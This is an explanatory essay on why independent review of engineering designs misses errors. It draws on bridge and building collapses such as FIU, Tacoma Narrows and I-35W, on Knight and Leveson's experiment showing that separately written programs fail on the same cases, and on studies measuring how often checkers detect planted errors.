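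FDOT's engineers came closest to finding the fault. At a meeting in June 2016, according to the department's draft minutes, they told FIGG to pay particular attention to interface shear at every construction stage when workers tightened the steel in the bridge. FIGG replied that the final design would verify the stresses at each step. FDOT did not ask to see the result. By its own account, it reviewed the plans only at a high level, did not examine the designer's calculations, and relied on the independent reviewer for the rest. The reviewer did not check interface shear at those stages. FDOT could have held back the plans, but the certificate gave it no reason to.

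### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February 2018, as workers removed the temporary supports and the span began to carry its own weight, they heard a loud crack. They found a fracture where member 11 met the deck. Bolton, Perez and Associates, which inspected the construction for the university, reported the fracture and asked whether the designers had expected it. FIGG answered on 7 March that MCM should seal it.

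Member 11 contained two long steel rods. Workers tightened them to squeeze the concrete lengthwise, so that it would not pull apart while the transporters held the span some way in from its ends. The plans called for loosening the rods once the span was on its piers, and workers did so within hours, on 10 March. The cracks at the node then grew much worse. Some became more than 40 times as wide as the 0.016 inches that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. The upper part of the node was moving north, away from the deck.

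MCM sent photographs to FIGG on 12 March and described some of the cracks as large and worrying. FIGG replied the next morning that it did not see a safety issue. That evening it recommended tightening the rods in member 11 again, reasoning that the cracks had been smaller before workers loosened them. MCM asked the company that did this work to return, and the company replied that FIGG needed to analyse the bridge first. MCM answered that FIGG already had.

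Tightening the rods would press the foot of member 11 onto the deck, which helped to hold it. But the rods ran along the slope of the member, so they also pushed its foot outwards. At the planned tension of 280 kips, each rod would add about 150 kips of clamping and about 240 kips of sliding force. Even on a rough, uncracked seam with a friction factor of 1, the extra push would exceed the extra grip. (The NTSB thought that the upper rod probably added little of either, because its lower end sat in concrete that was already breaking away.)

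A change to the design would have needed a new independent review. FIGG's engineer of record did not consider tightening the rods a change, because he thought it returned the span to its "pre-existing condition". The NTSB disagreed, because the span now rested on different supports and the width of the cracks indicated that steel in the joint had stretched permanently or broken, which tightening the rods could not undo. As with the Hyatt's rods, the person whose design was in question decided whether a change to it mattered.

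On the morning of 15 March, the engineer of record looked at the cracks and said they seemed more significant than in the photographs. He then told a meeting of the university, MCM, FDOT and Bolton, Perez that the cracks raised no safety concern. Bolton, Perez later said that someone at the meeting had asked for a review of the retensioning, including a peer review, before the work was done. MCM told Bolton, Perez that the crew was already on site. The bridge fell at 1:46 p.m., just after workers had tightened the rods.

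Several people at that meeting could have stopped the work or closed the road. FDOT had full authority over the road, and Bolton, Perez could have acted with FDOT and the university. FIGG and MCM had already arranged a full closure to move the span into place. Landsberg thought each organisation had assumed the bridge was safe if the engineer of record said so. An outside engineer with the photographs and calculations would have had a good chance of seeing the danger, but only if someone had first closed the road and postponed the work. Louis Berger would have been a poor choice for this second review because it had never checked the joint.

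### What Florida changed

In July 2019 Florida passed a law requiring FDOT to review the design of any transport project on, under or over the department's land, whoever pays for it. The review must check that the design complies with the department's standards, but it may still not include a full recalculation.

The NTSB asked FDOT to require that independent reviewers of complex bridges check the forces at every node. It also wanted reviewers to submit proof of their qualifications before signing a final certificate. If structural cracks appear during construction, the NTSB wanted the responsible parties to close the bridge and the road below, and to support the span's whole weight before work resumes. That rule would probably have saved all six lives even if no one had found the design error.

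FDOT has since tightened its process. Its manual, FDOT (2021), classifies as complex every type of bridge not on a list of simpler structures. Under later guidance, FDOT (2024), only firms the department has approved in advance may submit designs, a rule that now covers pedestrian bridges. The guidance still requires the independent reviewer to supply certificates at both 90 and 100 percent completion, including the interim certificate that was missing in Miami.

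None of the NTSB's recommendations concerns who chooses the reviewer or sets the fee. A designer could follow all of them and still hire the lowest bidder as reviewer. The Bavarian system prevents this by assigning reviewers and fixing their fees. ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, written by a committee of engineers, stresses the importance of defining roles and responsibilities in projects where one contractor both designs and builds.

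### The Quebec Bridge

Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer for the Quebec Bridge over the St Lawrence River, resisted any outside review. He was one of the most respected bridge engineers in North America, and his job was to approve the Phoenix Bridge Company's design. In 1903 engineers in the Canadian government's railway department questioned the high stresses he allowed in the steel, and the department proposed that its own engineer examine the plans. Cooper objected that this would make him a subordinate and travelled to Ottawa to argue his case. The department gave way, and its approval became a formality.

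Cooper had lengthened the main span from 1,600 feet to 1,800, but the designers kept using an earlier estimate of the bridge's weight. By early 1906 it was clear that the steel would weigh about 73 million pounds instead of 62 million. By then the company had made much of the steel and put some of it up. Cooper judged that the extra stress was acceptable and let the work continue. A second engineer who recalculated the weight for the longer span could have found the error before anyone cut the steel.

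In August 1907 Cooper's young site inspector, Norman McLure, reported that some of the large compression members at the bottom of the bridge were bending. One went from three-quarters of an inch out of line to two and a quarter inches in about a week. The company's engineers maintained that the members had been bent before workers installed them. McLure went to New York to see Cooper, who had not visited the site since the steelwork began. On 29 August Cooper telegraphed the company's office in Pennsylvania to put no more load on the bridge. The office did not pass on the order in time, and the bridge fell that afternoon, killing 75 workers.

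The royal commission that investigated the Quebec Bridge collapse blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the bridge company's chief designer. Unlike the engineer of record in Miami, Cooper eventually recognised the danger. But he was hundreds of miles away, and nobody at the site was willing to stop the work without him.

### The State Audit Office tower in Bangkok

In Bangkok, investigators have questioned whether an approval was genuine. On 28 March 2025, an earthquake in Myanmar, about 1,000 kilometres away, brought down the unfinished headquarters of Thailand's State Audit Office, a tower of more than 30 storeys. The collapse killed 95 people, according to the broadcaster Thai PBS (2026). Other towers in the city swayed but remained standing.

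Thai investigators alleged faults in both the design and the construction, particularly in the concrete walls around the lift shafts, which help a tower resist sideways forces. An engineer whose signature appeared on project documents said someone had forged it. If he is right, the documents recorded a check he never made, and nobody who relied on them confirmed it with him. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and they do not establish how much the design was to blame.

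The strength of the concrete is also in dispute. According to the Thai news site posttoday (2026), two large companies among the defendants asked the criminal court in July 2026 to have the concrete retested in Switzerland, after the court had turned down an earlier request.

In November, a court found a Chinese executive and Thai shareholders guilty of operating a business illegally, according to ABC News' *A Chinese executive is convicted in a case* (2026). The executive ran the Thai branch of a Chinese state-owned contractor that helped to build the tower. Caixin's *泰国审计署大楼倒塌案再有进展 中铁经理被判入狱三年* (2026) reported that he received three years in prison for a scheme in which Thai citizens held shares on the company's behalf. The verdict did not address why the building fell.

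The Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that on 27 November the audit office said prosecutors were calling witnesses about the collapse. The office now plans to renovate its existing premises and said that nobody connected with the collapsed tower would supervise the work.

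## Looking for errors that designer and reviewer share

An outside firm with enough money, time and authority can still approve a bad design if its engineers reason as the designer did. A shared error is one that designer and reviewer both make or overlook because they use the same assumption, method, code or tool. The design of Sleipner A contained one. A reviewer who corrected the forces but used the same concrete code would probably still have passed the tricell walls. A second and third reviewer using that code would have agreed, and the owner might have taken their agreement as further evidence that the walls were safe.

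### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables strung between towers. Engineers used to stiffen the deck with deep trusses so that it would not sag under heavy vehicles. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan developed the deflection theory, which gave them a reason to use shallower trusses. A heavy deck pulls the cables taut, so a truck barely changes their shape. The longer and heavier the span, the less stiff the deck itself needs to be. Leon Moisseiff translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge, finished in 1909. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with almost no stiffening truss.

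The theory also saved money, which largely decided the design of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, according to STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022). Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had planned an $11 million bridge with a main span of 2,600 feet and trusses 25 feet deep. The Public Works Administration, a federal agency helping to pay for the bridge, apparently thought this excessive. Moisseiff's cheaper design, for which the federal government provided $6.4 million, had a span of 2,800 feet and replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep. The girders' depth was 1/350 of the span, compared with 1/104 for Eldridge's trusses. The cables were only 39 feet apart, which made the bridge narrower for its length than any before it.

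The state asked three engineers to review the design. They reported in August 1938 that they had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and girders, but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They did consider the narrow deck, but they judged it by the deflection theory, which had also been used to design it. They wrote that, under this theory, the only limit on narrowness was how far the wind could push the deck sideways before drivers became uncomfortable. They thought the span could be even longer at the same width.

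T. L. Condron, whom The News Tribune (1940) identified as consulting engineer for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal lender, was less comfortable because the deck was so narrow. He wrote that he was not qualified to check a long suspension bridge and that the design was probably sound, but he recommended that the state seriously consider a wider deck before it signed a contract.

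The state's toll bridge authority kept Moisseiff's width. Condron had no calculation to support his unease, and three engineers had just explained why the width did not matter. A wider deck would also have cost more, and the state had already lost its more expensive design. Eldridge objected to Moisseiff's changes too, and later complained that "the men who held the purse-strings were the whip-crackers".

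The bridge opened in July 1940 and fell on 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its design allowed for 120, according to STRUCTURE. The force of a steady wind increases with the square of its speed, so a steady wind of 42 miles per hour would have pushed on the bridge with about an eighth of the force it could withstand:

(42 / 120)² = 0.12.

A static load check treats the wind as a constant push, and by that measure the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was more than strong enough. The federal board that investigated its collapse concluded in 1941 that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that engineers usually considered, including wind. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the board's conclusions.

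The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had been rising and falling in waves since its construction. On its last morning, it was moving up and down 38 times a minute when the motion suddenly changed to a twist at 12 cycles a minute. The roadway tilted as much as 45 degrees each way. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* describes the likely mechanism, called torsional flutter. A twisting deck changes the flow of air around it, and the air can push it further before the steel springs back. If the pushes keep time with the motion, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing, the deck gains more energy in each cycle than it loses, and the twisting grows. The force depends on how the deck is moving, so an engineer cannot find it by looking up a wind pressure in a table.

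Engineers still disagree about what turned the waves into a twist. The federal board suspected a clamp that slipped on one of the cables. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) cites writers who see no consensus, and proposes that the structure's own behaviour under large movements was enough to cause the twist. In all these theories, the bridge twisted partly because its span was long, light, shallow and narrow. Condron had not predicted the twisting, but a wider deck would have resisted it better.

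Wind had already destroyed the Wheeling Bridge in 1854 and the Niagara-Clifton Bridge in 1889. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed a century of such failures and wrote that the problem "had simply been forgotten". According to WSDOT, the leading designers of the 1930s attributed the old failures to heavy traffic and poor workmanship.

Even Eldridge, who disliked the design, told a newspaper that the bouncing was harmless. He reasoned that the deck could rise and fall 10 feet or more with the temperature, so a four-foot bounce was well within its limits. But he was comparing a slow movement with a fast, repeated one. David Glenn, the Public Works Administration's engineer on site, did warn of faults in the design and refused to recommend accepting the bridge. The agency accepted it anyway and fired him after the story became public,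 according to WSDOT.

The federal board nevertheless found the agencies "entirely justified" in trusting the consultants' reputation. This finding deserves less weight than the board's technical ones because one of its three members, Othmar Ammann, had designed the George Washington Bridge using the same theory and had worked extensively with Moisseiff.

### The gusset plates of the I-35W bridge

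Reviewers of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis could have found the design error with a routine calculation, but their usual checks left out the part that needed it. The bridge fell into the Mississippi during the evening rush on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145, according to the NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008).

Steel trusses held up the road. At each joint, a pair of flat steel sheets called gusset plates connected the truss members. The designers, Sverdrup & Parcel, had specified half-inch plates at some heavily loaded joints that needed plates about an inch thick. The fault affected 8 of the 112 joints in the main trusses, according to MPR News' *NTSB* (2008).

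Holt and Hartmann (2008), in *Adequacy of the U10 & L11 Gusset Plate Designs*, reconstructed the calculation for the Federal Highway Administration. At the joint called U10, whose plates failed early in the collapse, one diagonal member pushed with up to 2,288 kips and another pulled with up to 1,975. Because one pushed and the other pulled, their horizontal parts acted in the same direction, and together they tried to shear the plates along a horizontal line with a force of 2,723 kips. Along that line, each plate was 100 inches long and half an inch thick, so the two plates had 100 square inches of steel to resist the force:

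2,723 / 100 = 27.2 kips per square inch.

The bridge code of the time allowed 15, so demand was 1.81 times capacity. Plates an inch thick would have reduced the ratio to 0.91.

| Joint | Plate thickness (inches) | Shear demand divided by capacity |
|---|---|---|
| U6 | 1 | 0.98 |
| U10 | 1/2 | 1.81 |
| U12 | 1 | 0.11 |
| L9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| L11 | 1/2 | 2.07 |
| L13 | 1 | 0.36 |

These ratios compare the calculated stress in the plates with the stress the code allowed. The allowed stress is well below the stress that breaks steel, so a ratio of 2 does not mean that a plate should have failed at once. The calculation also combines the largest force in each member, though those forces need not occur together. Holt and Hartmann followed ordinary design practice in making both choices, and the plates fell far short of what that practice requires.

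A reviewer could have done the same calculation in the 1960s, because the drawings gave the forces in the members. An even simpler check, measuring the free edges of the plates with a ruler, would have given the reviewer reason to question U10. The code required a stiffener on any free edge longer than 48 times the plate's thickness, or 24 inches for a half-inch plate, and the U10 plates broke this rule.

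Sverdrup & Parcel's surviving calculations used sound methods and covered the main truss members and the gusset plates of the smaller floor trusses. The NTSB wrote in January 2008 that investigators could not find any calculations for the main-truss gusset plates, so they could not tell whether someone had miscalculated, made a drafting error or made some other mistake. The firm's review had missed the problem. In its final report, the NTSB blamed the firm's quality control, which did not ensure that anyone performed the right calculations, and inadequate review by state and federal officials.

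Engineers had further chances to notice the problem. Reports from 1979 and 1995 calculated how much traffic the bridge could safely carry, known as its load rating, and renovations in 1977 and 1998 made the bridge heavier. But engineers generally left gusset plates out of load ratings. MPR News' *Why did no one ever look at the gusset plates?* (2008) reported that they assumed the plates would not be the weakest point, and that their software usually modelled only the main members. The ratings therefore could not have shown that this assumption was wrong.

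Outside experts from the University of Minnesota and the engineering firm URS examined the bridge for fatigue cracks, which had appeared on several other bridges in the state. Engineers also had a warning about gusset plates when some failed in 1996 on the I-90 bridge over the Grand River in Ohio, but they continued to leave them out of load ratings until the Minneapolis collapse. Deficient gusset plates were then found on other bridges in Minnesota.

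On the day of the collapse, a repaving crew had placed equipment, sand and gravel on two closed lanes. The NTSB concluded that this load, the traffic and the weight added by the renovations together broke the U10 plates. A reviewer who had listed every part of the bridge and noted which calculation covered each would have found no calculation for those plates.

### The floors of the Eindhoven car park

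A reviewer may also give little attention to a product that has worked in many other buildings. On 27 May 2017, part of a nearly finished car park at Eindhoven Airport in the Netherlands collapsed, though nobody was hurt. To make the floors, the builders had laid factory-made concrete planks side by side and poured more concrete on top, with hollow plastic balls inside to save weight. Dutch builders had used such planks in floors for years.

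The weak point was the seam between planks. When a floor sags, its underside stretches, and steel bars near the bottom resist the pull. In this kind of floor, those bars stop at the edge of each plank, so the pull has to pass up into the poured concrete, along short bars that cross the seam, and down into the next plank. This works only if the poured concrete grips the plank firmly. The joint in the Florida bridge also depended on the grip between old and new concrete.

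The planks at Eindhoven had a smooth upper surface that gave a poor grip. The seams also ran across the direction in which the floor bent most, where the pull was greatest. Investigators concluded that the connection at the seams was too weak and that heat on the day of the collapse had added to the bending.

A reviewer could have checked the amount of steel in the floor and found enough, but also needed to check whether the force could get from one piece of steel to the next. The weakness lay in a common way of building, so the Dutch government had owners of other buildings with similar floors investigate them, and some had to strengthen theirs. A shared error can put many buildings at risk, even if different engineers designed them and different reviewers approved them.

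### Twenty-seven programs

Collapses show that designers and reviewers can share errors, but not how often people who work separately make errors in the same place. Computer scientists have measured this for programmers. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same task, the programs run side by side, and the computer acts on the majority's answer. The idea came from hardware, where a spare part helps because two parts seldom wear out at the same time. If programs also failed independently, two would rarely be wrong at once.

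*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, describes a test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

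Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much further from independence. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and one of the California programs failed 936 times. If the two had been independent, they would probably never have failed on the same case, since the expected number is

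323 × 936 / 1,000,000 = 0.3.

In fact, the California program failed in all 323 of the cases that defeated the Virginia one.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson later found that programs with different mistakes could also fail on the same inputs, if those inputs were hard to handle correctly. A designer and reviewer could likewise both misjudge a difficult joint for different reasons.

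Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the student programmers had used casual methods and tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They pointed to a UCLA study of six programs, with stricter procedures, in which only one of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical to a fault in another program. They also argued that a vote among programs gives a wrong answer only if most of them make similar errors.

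Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The UCLA team had counted faults but never tested whether the programs failed together. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the methods, leaving the programmers little room to differ. Counting the votes on each output separately, as one critic had suggested, did not change Knight and Leveson's results. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson with 20 programs from four universities, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

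The reply is convincing on independence, particularly because of the NASA result. The critics had a stronger case on scale, since student programs of a few hundred lines may not represent large professional projects, as Knight and Leveson acknowledged. Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still called the size of the effect debatable; Lyu was one of the original critics. Interest has revived now that language models can write many versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), though models may also share mistakes.

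On average, a majority vote among three programs still failed only about one-seventeenth as often as a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than one six-hundredth as often. Reviewing a bridge differs from writing a program, so neither figure applies directly to structures, but an owner who assumes that two separate checks fail independently is likely to overestimate what the second one adds.

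### Choosing a reviewer who differs

The students in Virginia and California were 3,000 miles apart, and their programs still failed on the same cases, so hiring a reviewer from another firm or city may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers deliberately look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. Someone commissioning a review could likewise ask what the designer and reviewer would both rely on, and then order a check that does not rely on it.

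Finding an error that designer and reviewer share often requires a different method. Adding up the forces by hand would have exposed the error in Sleipner's computer model, because a hand calculation does not depend on the model's mesh. At Tacoma, however, a second calculation that also used static loads would have confirmed the first. British checkers of highway structures face a related problem once they have agreed to the designer's loads and methods, much as UCLA's programmers worked from a specification that already prescribed their methods.

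A reviewer with different training can find an error that another calculation would miss. A specialist in airflow might have asked how the Tacoma deck would move, and an engineer who tests concrete joints might have asked what held the Eindhoven planks to the concrete above. But such outsiders have less authority. Condron noticed the narrow deck but deferred to the specialists, who answered him with their own theory. An owner could make up for this by requiring the designer to answer an outsider's question with a test, or with a calculation that does not use the disputed assumption.

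Physical tests are valuable because the behavior of air and concrete doesn't depend on the engineers' theories. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington tested a 54-foot model of the Tacoma bridge in a wind tunnel, but only because the real deck was already moving. He recommended changes to the girders, and the authority had ordered the steel for some of them when the bridge fell. The federal board doubted that any such measures could have made up for the bridge's flexibility. The same tests in 1938 could have shown the problem before the deck was built.

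People still choose what to test, and they can overlook the same things as the designer. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests may make the same mistakes as people who write programs. Similarly, the Tacoma bridge would probably have passed a physical test that loaded its deck with parked trucks. Wind-tunnel tests of bridges are now commonplace, according to WSDOT, so engineers no longer have to rely on a reviewer to think of them.

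## How often a check finds an error that is there

The cases so far mostly involve checks that failed. They can't show how often checks succeed, because an error corrected on paper seldom leaves a public record. To judge what a review is worth, an owner would want to know its detection rate, the share of a design's errors that the review finds. If ten designs contain one error each, a review with a detection rate of 80 percent will miss about two of the errors.

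Missed errors are hard to count, so it is hard to know what share of errors a check finds. A reviewer who reports four errors may have found all of them, or four out of twenty. Researchers therefore set tasks with known answers, or plant errors in a piece of work and see who notices. Few have done this with structural engineering, and much of the research dates from the 1980s. According to Ren and colleagues, researchers largely neglected human error in structures during the 2000s, and recent papers are more often about the causes of errors than about ways to model their effects.

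### Errors in single design tasks

Robert Melchers of Monash University in Australia began by studying how often people make errors. A structural calculation consists of many small steps, such as looking up a number in a table or multiplying two figures. Melchers tested 423 engineering students on three kinds of step. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) lists the error rates he found, along with one that Beeby and Taylor measured among professional engineers in 1973.

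| Task | People tested | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a given value in a table | Students | 1.26% |
| Do a one-step calculation | Students | 1.28% |
| Compare values in a table and pick the right one | Students | 1.35% |
| Read a value off a design chart | Professional engineers | 2.0% |

Melchers ignored differences of up to 2.5 percent in the calculations, since rounding could explain them. Beeby and Taylor allowed 3 percent for the charts. Some of the calculation errors were misplaced decimal points, which make an answer wrong by a factor of ten or more. The error rate rose roughly in proportion to the length of the calculation, reaching 6.4 percent for five steps.

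These rates are low, but a design has many steps. If an engineer does 50 one-step calculations and each has the same 1.28 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.9872⁵⁰ = 0.47.

The assumption of equal chances is probably wrong. In a survey of 25 similar design tasks, Stewart found an average error rate of 1.63 percent, and the results best fitted a formula in which the chance of error varies. If it does, errors tend to cluster, so more designs are free of errors than the simple calculation implies, but the flawed ones contain more errors each. A reviewer who finds one error therefore has some reason to look harder for others.

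Melchers also studied longer tasks. He mailed out a survey on the design of a one-storey steel frame and compared the answers with a prediction built from the error rates for single steps. In *Human Error in Structural Design Tasks* (Melchers, 1989), he reported reasonable agreement between the two. He and Mark Stewart did similar work on choosing loads, which involves looking up a value, finding a reduction factor for the wind and doing a short calculation. In an overview, Stewart and Melchers (1989) reported that the research had also pointed to parts of the design codes that practitioners were prone to misinterpret. This matters for checking because a reviewer may misread a clause in the same way the designer did.

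Most of these studies measure what Stewart calls slips, which are unconscious errors such as a wrong sum. He uses "mistakes" for errors that follow from a deliberate choice, such as using an unsuitable combination of loads. The engineers at Hartford and Tacoma made mistakes in this sense, since they chose their assumptions and believed them.

### Planted errors in a wind calculation

In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) studied three ways of finding errors: self-checking, detailed checking by an independent engineer, and overview checking, which looks at the work more broadly without going through every step. They studied self-checking by reassessing the examination answers of engineering undergraduates, and the other two by surveying practising engineers.

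Stewart and Melchers's 1985 report *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV Efficiency in Design Checking* describes a survey in which practising structural engineers checked wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame. Stewart and Melchers had planted several errors in the calculations, and they compared how well the engineers checked with the time they spent and the size of each error. They measured size both by how wrong the number was and by how much it changed the design. These measures can differ widely, because a figure that is wrong by half may hardly matter if it concerns a small load, while a 10 percent error in the main wind pressure affects every part of the frame. A reviewer who looks only for odd numbers will tend to find errors that are numerically large but have little effect on the design.

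Stewart and Melchers wanted to know whether a formula could predict how well a check works. In 1980 Kupfer and Rackwitz had proposed one based on the time spent:

share of errors found = 1 − e^(−kt),

where t is the time and k measures how efficient the checker is. If the first hour reveals half the errors, the second reveals half of the remainder, for a total of 75 percent, and the third brings the total to 87.5. Each hour is worth less than the one before, which is plausible. But the formula also implies that a reviewer with enough time will find everything, and no amount of time with the deflection theory would have led Moisseiff's reviewers to flutter. Other early models treated a series of checks as independent of each other, an assumption that failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

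After the wind-load survey, Stewart and Melchers judged the published models too simplistic. In *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989), they proposed a separate model for each type of check, taking account of the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience. They compared these models with "the limited data obtained from the surveys" and described the results as preliminary.

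These data cannot establish a general detection rate for real offices. A student in an examination has a time limit and, unlike a designer, can't return to the work the next morning. Examination questions also supply most of the loads, so the student has little chance to forget one. The practising engineers were more representative, but they checked a short calculation for a simple building, without a client waiting for the result. If they suspected that the researchers had planted errors, they may have looked harder than a reviewer who expects the work to be sound. Software also now does much of the arithmetic and table reading that the early studies tested, which leaves errors in what the engineer tells the software to do.

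Later researchers have used numbers for checking efficiency that readers could mistake for measurements. For example, Ren and colleagues report that in another of Stewart and Melchers's models, checking improved safety most when its efficiency was between 0.6 and 0.9. That range is a result of the model and doesn't mean that real reviewers find 60 to 90 percent of errors.

### A catapult with the wrong arm

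The clearest experiment concerns a mechanical device rather than a building, but the participants were experienced engineers and the error was in a computer model. For *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, Savoie and Frey (2012) recruited 54 technical staff at Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company that works mainly on space and defence. The participants had a median of 12 years' experience, and most had graduate degrees.

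Each engineer worked alone with a simulation of a toy catapult and tried to land the ball as close as possible to a target 2.44 metres away. They chose one of two settings for each of seven inputs, such as the launch angle, the number of rubber bands and the material of the throwing arm. Savoie and Frey had swapped the masses of the two arms, so the simulation treated the aluminium arm as lighter than the magnesium arm, when it is actually heavier. A heavier arm throws less far, so the simulation was wrong about which arm was better. The error was large because the arm had the third-strongest effect of the seven inputs.

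Savoie and Frey told the engineers to treat the model as though a colleague had sent it and they were running it for the first time. They did not tell the engineers that it contained a mistake. From the second run on, the engineers had to predict the result before running the model.

Half the engineers, chosen at random, changed one input at a time and kept each change that brought the ball closer to the target. The other half followed a fractional factorial design, which changes several inputs at once. With seven inputs and eight runs, any two runs differ in four inputs. Statisticians like such designs because every run helps estimate every input's effect, which makes the estimates more precise.

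At the end, Savoie and Frey asked the engineers whether the results had seemed reasonable. Of the 27 who had changed one input at a time, 14 said there was a problem and traced it to the arm. Only 1 of the 27 who had used the factorial plan did so. If the method had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in ten thousand experiments.

### Why one change at a time helped

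An engineer who changes only the arm, from magnesium to aluminium, expects a shorter throw because aluminium is heavier. The faulty model gives a longer throw, and only the change of arm can be the cause.

Now suppose the engineer changes the arm, lowers the launch angle, removes a rubber band and cools the air between two runs. The lower angle should lengthen the throw and the other three changes should shorten it, so the engineer must estimate the size of each effect to know what to expect. Based on the effects that Savoie and Frey list, and ignoring interactions between the inputs, the correct model would give a much shorter throw. In the faulty model, the arm's wrong effect almost exactly cancels the combined effect of the other three changes, so the ball lands about where it did before, which few people would find suspicious.

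Two judges watched video recordings of the engineers and rated whether each result surprised them.

| How the engineer varied the inputs | Surprised when the error affected the comparison | Surprised when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 22 of 26 (85%) | 52 of 131 (40%) |
| Several at once | 22 of 46 (48%) | 43 of 102 (42%) |

The engineers who changed one input at a time showed surprise about twice as often when a result was wrong as when it was correct. Those who used the factorial plan showed surprise about as often in either case. Savoie and Frey write that the first group was almost four times as likely to show surprise when the result was wrong, but that ratio compares how often the engineers showed no surprise.

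The judges saw surprise in 22 comparisons in the first group, but only 14 engineers identified the mistake, so several engineers probably accepted a result that had surprised them. The Hartford engineers did much the same when they heard how far the roof had sagged.

Knowledge of the subject helped, but less than the method did. Before the task, Savoie and Frey asked each engineer to predict which way each input would move the ball, and scored the answers. They then fitted an equation for the chance of identifying the mistake:

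log odds = −0.105 − 3.518 × method + 1.100 × knowledge.

In the equation, method is 0 for changing one thing at a time and 1 for the factorial plan, and knowledge is the number of standard deviations above the average score. An engineer with average knowledge has a 47 percent chance of finding the error by changing one thing at a time and a 3 percent chance with the factorial plan. Knowledge one standard deviation above average raises the chances to 73 and 7 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because only one engineer in the factorial group found the error, but even the low end of Savoie and Frey's range is a large difference.

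The complexity of the comparisons may not fully explain why the engineers missed the error. At the end of the factorial plan, they received an estimate of each input's separate effect. The estimate for the arm was in the wrong direction, yet all but one engineer still failed to identify the problem. Savoie and Frey suggest that the engineers may have been reluctant to object to results produced by a statistical method. The engineers may also have forgotten what they had expected, or been too tired from following the plan to question the output.

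Savoie and Frey tested one model with one error in one organisation, and warn that the result may not carry over to others. Their 52 percent is also not a detection rate for design review, because the participants were trying to improve a design. A reviewer sets out to find errors and might do better. Savoie and Frey also required participants to predict each result, to reduce inattention, so engineers who run a model without predicting anything might do worse.

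The practical advice still takes little effort to follow. Savoie and Frey recommend starting from a case the engineer understands well and changing as little as possible until it is clear which way the answer should move. For a roof, a reviewer could double the snow load, change nothing else, and see whether the forces respond as expected.

This test works only if the error changes the pattern of the results. On Sleipner A, a reviewer who doubled the water pressure would have seen the shear force double, as it should, although both values would have been about half the correct ones. Changing the mesh would have been more useful. If the reviewer had divided the wall into smaller pieces and kept the same pressure, the computed shear would probably have changed even though the load had not, and the reviewer would have had to ask why.

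### Errors that engineers remember finding

More recent evidence from structural engineering comes mainly from interviews. James Hanson, a civil engineering professor at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, asked engineers to describe errors they had come across. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) reports on 87 of these. In 39 cases, the engineer interviewed had found the error in someone else's work, or someone else had found it in theirs. In 14, nobody found the error until the work had reached the field.

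Engineers caught 73 of the 87 errors, or 84 percent, before construction. The true share is probably lower, because the count leaves out errors that nobody has found. The count also depends on what the interviewees remembered and were willing to admit. STRUCTURE magazine suggests that they may have described more errors in other people's work than in their own because they spent much of their time reviewing that work, or because they preferred not to discuss their own errors.

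ASEE Prism's *Blinded by the Byte*, in which Hanson describes his research and teaching, gives a similar figure of nearly one-fifth for errors found in the field. It adds that engineers had found two-fifths of the errors using skills that someone had taught them, which suggests that training can improve checking. Hanson (2021), in *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, extended the work to 145 pieces of information about errors from interviews with 35 engineers. This larger collection helps show how engineers find errors, but it still includes only errors they remembered, not the ones they missed.

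A firm could estimate how many errors a design contains by having two reviewers check it separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first found. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, the design contained 30. The two reviewers found 25 different errors between them, so they both missed about 5.

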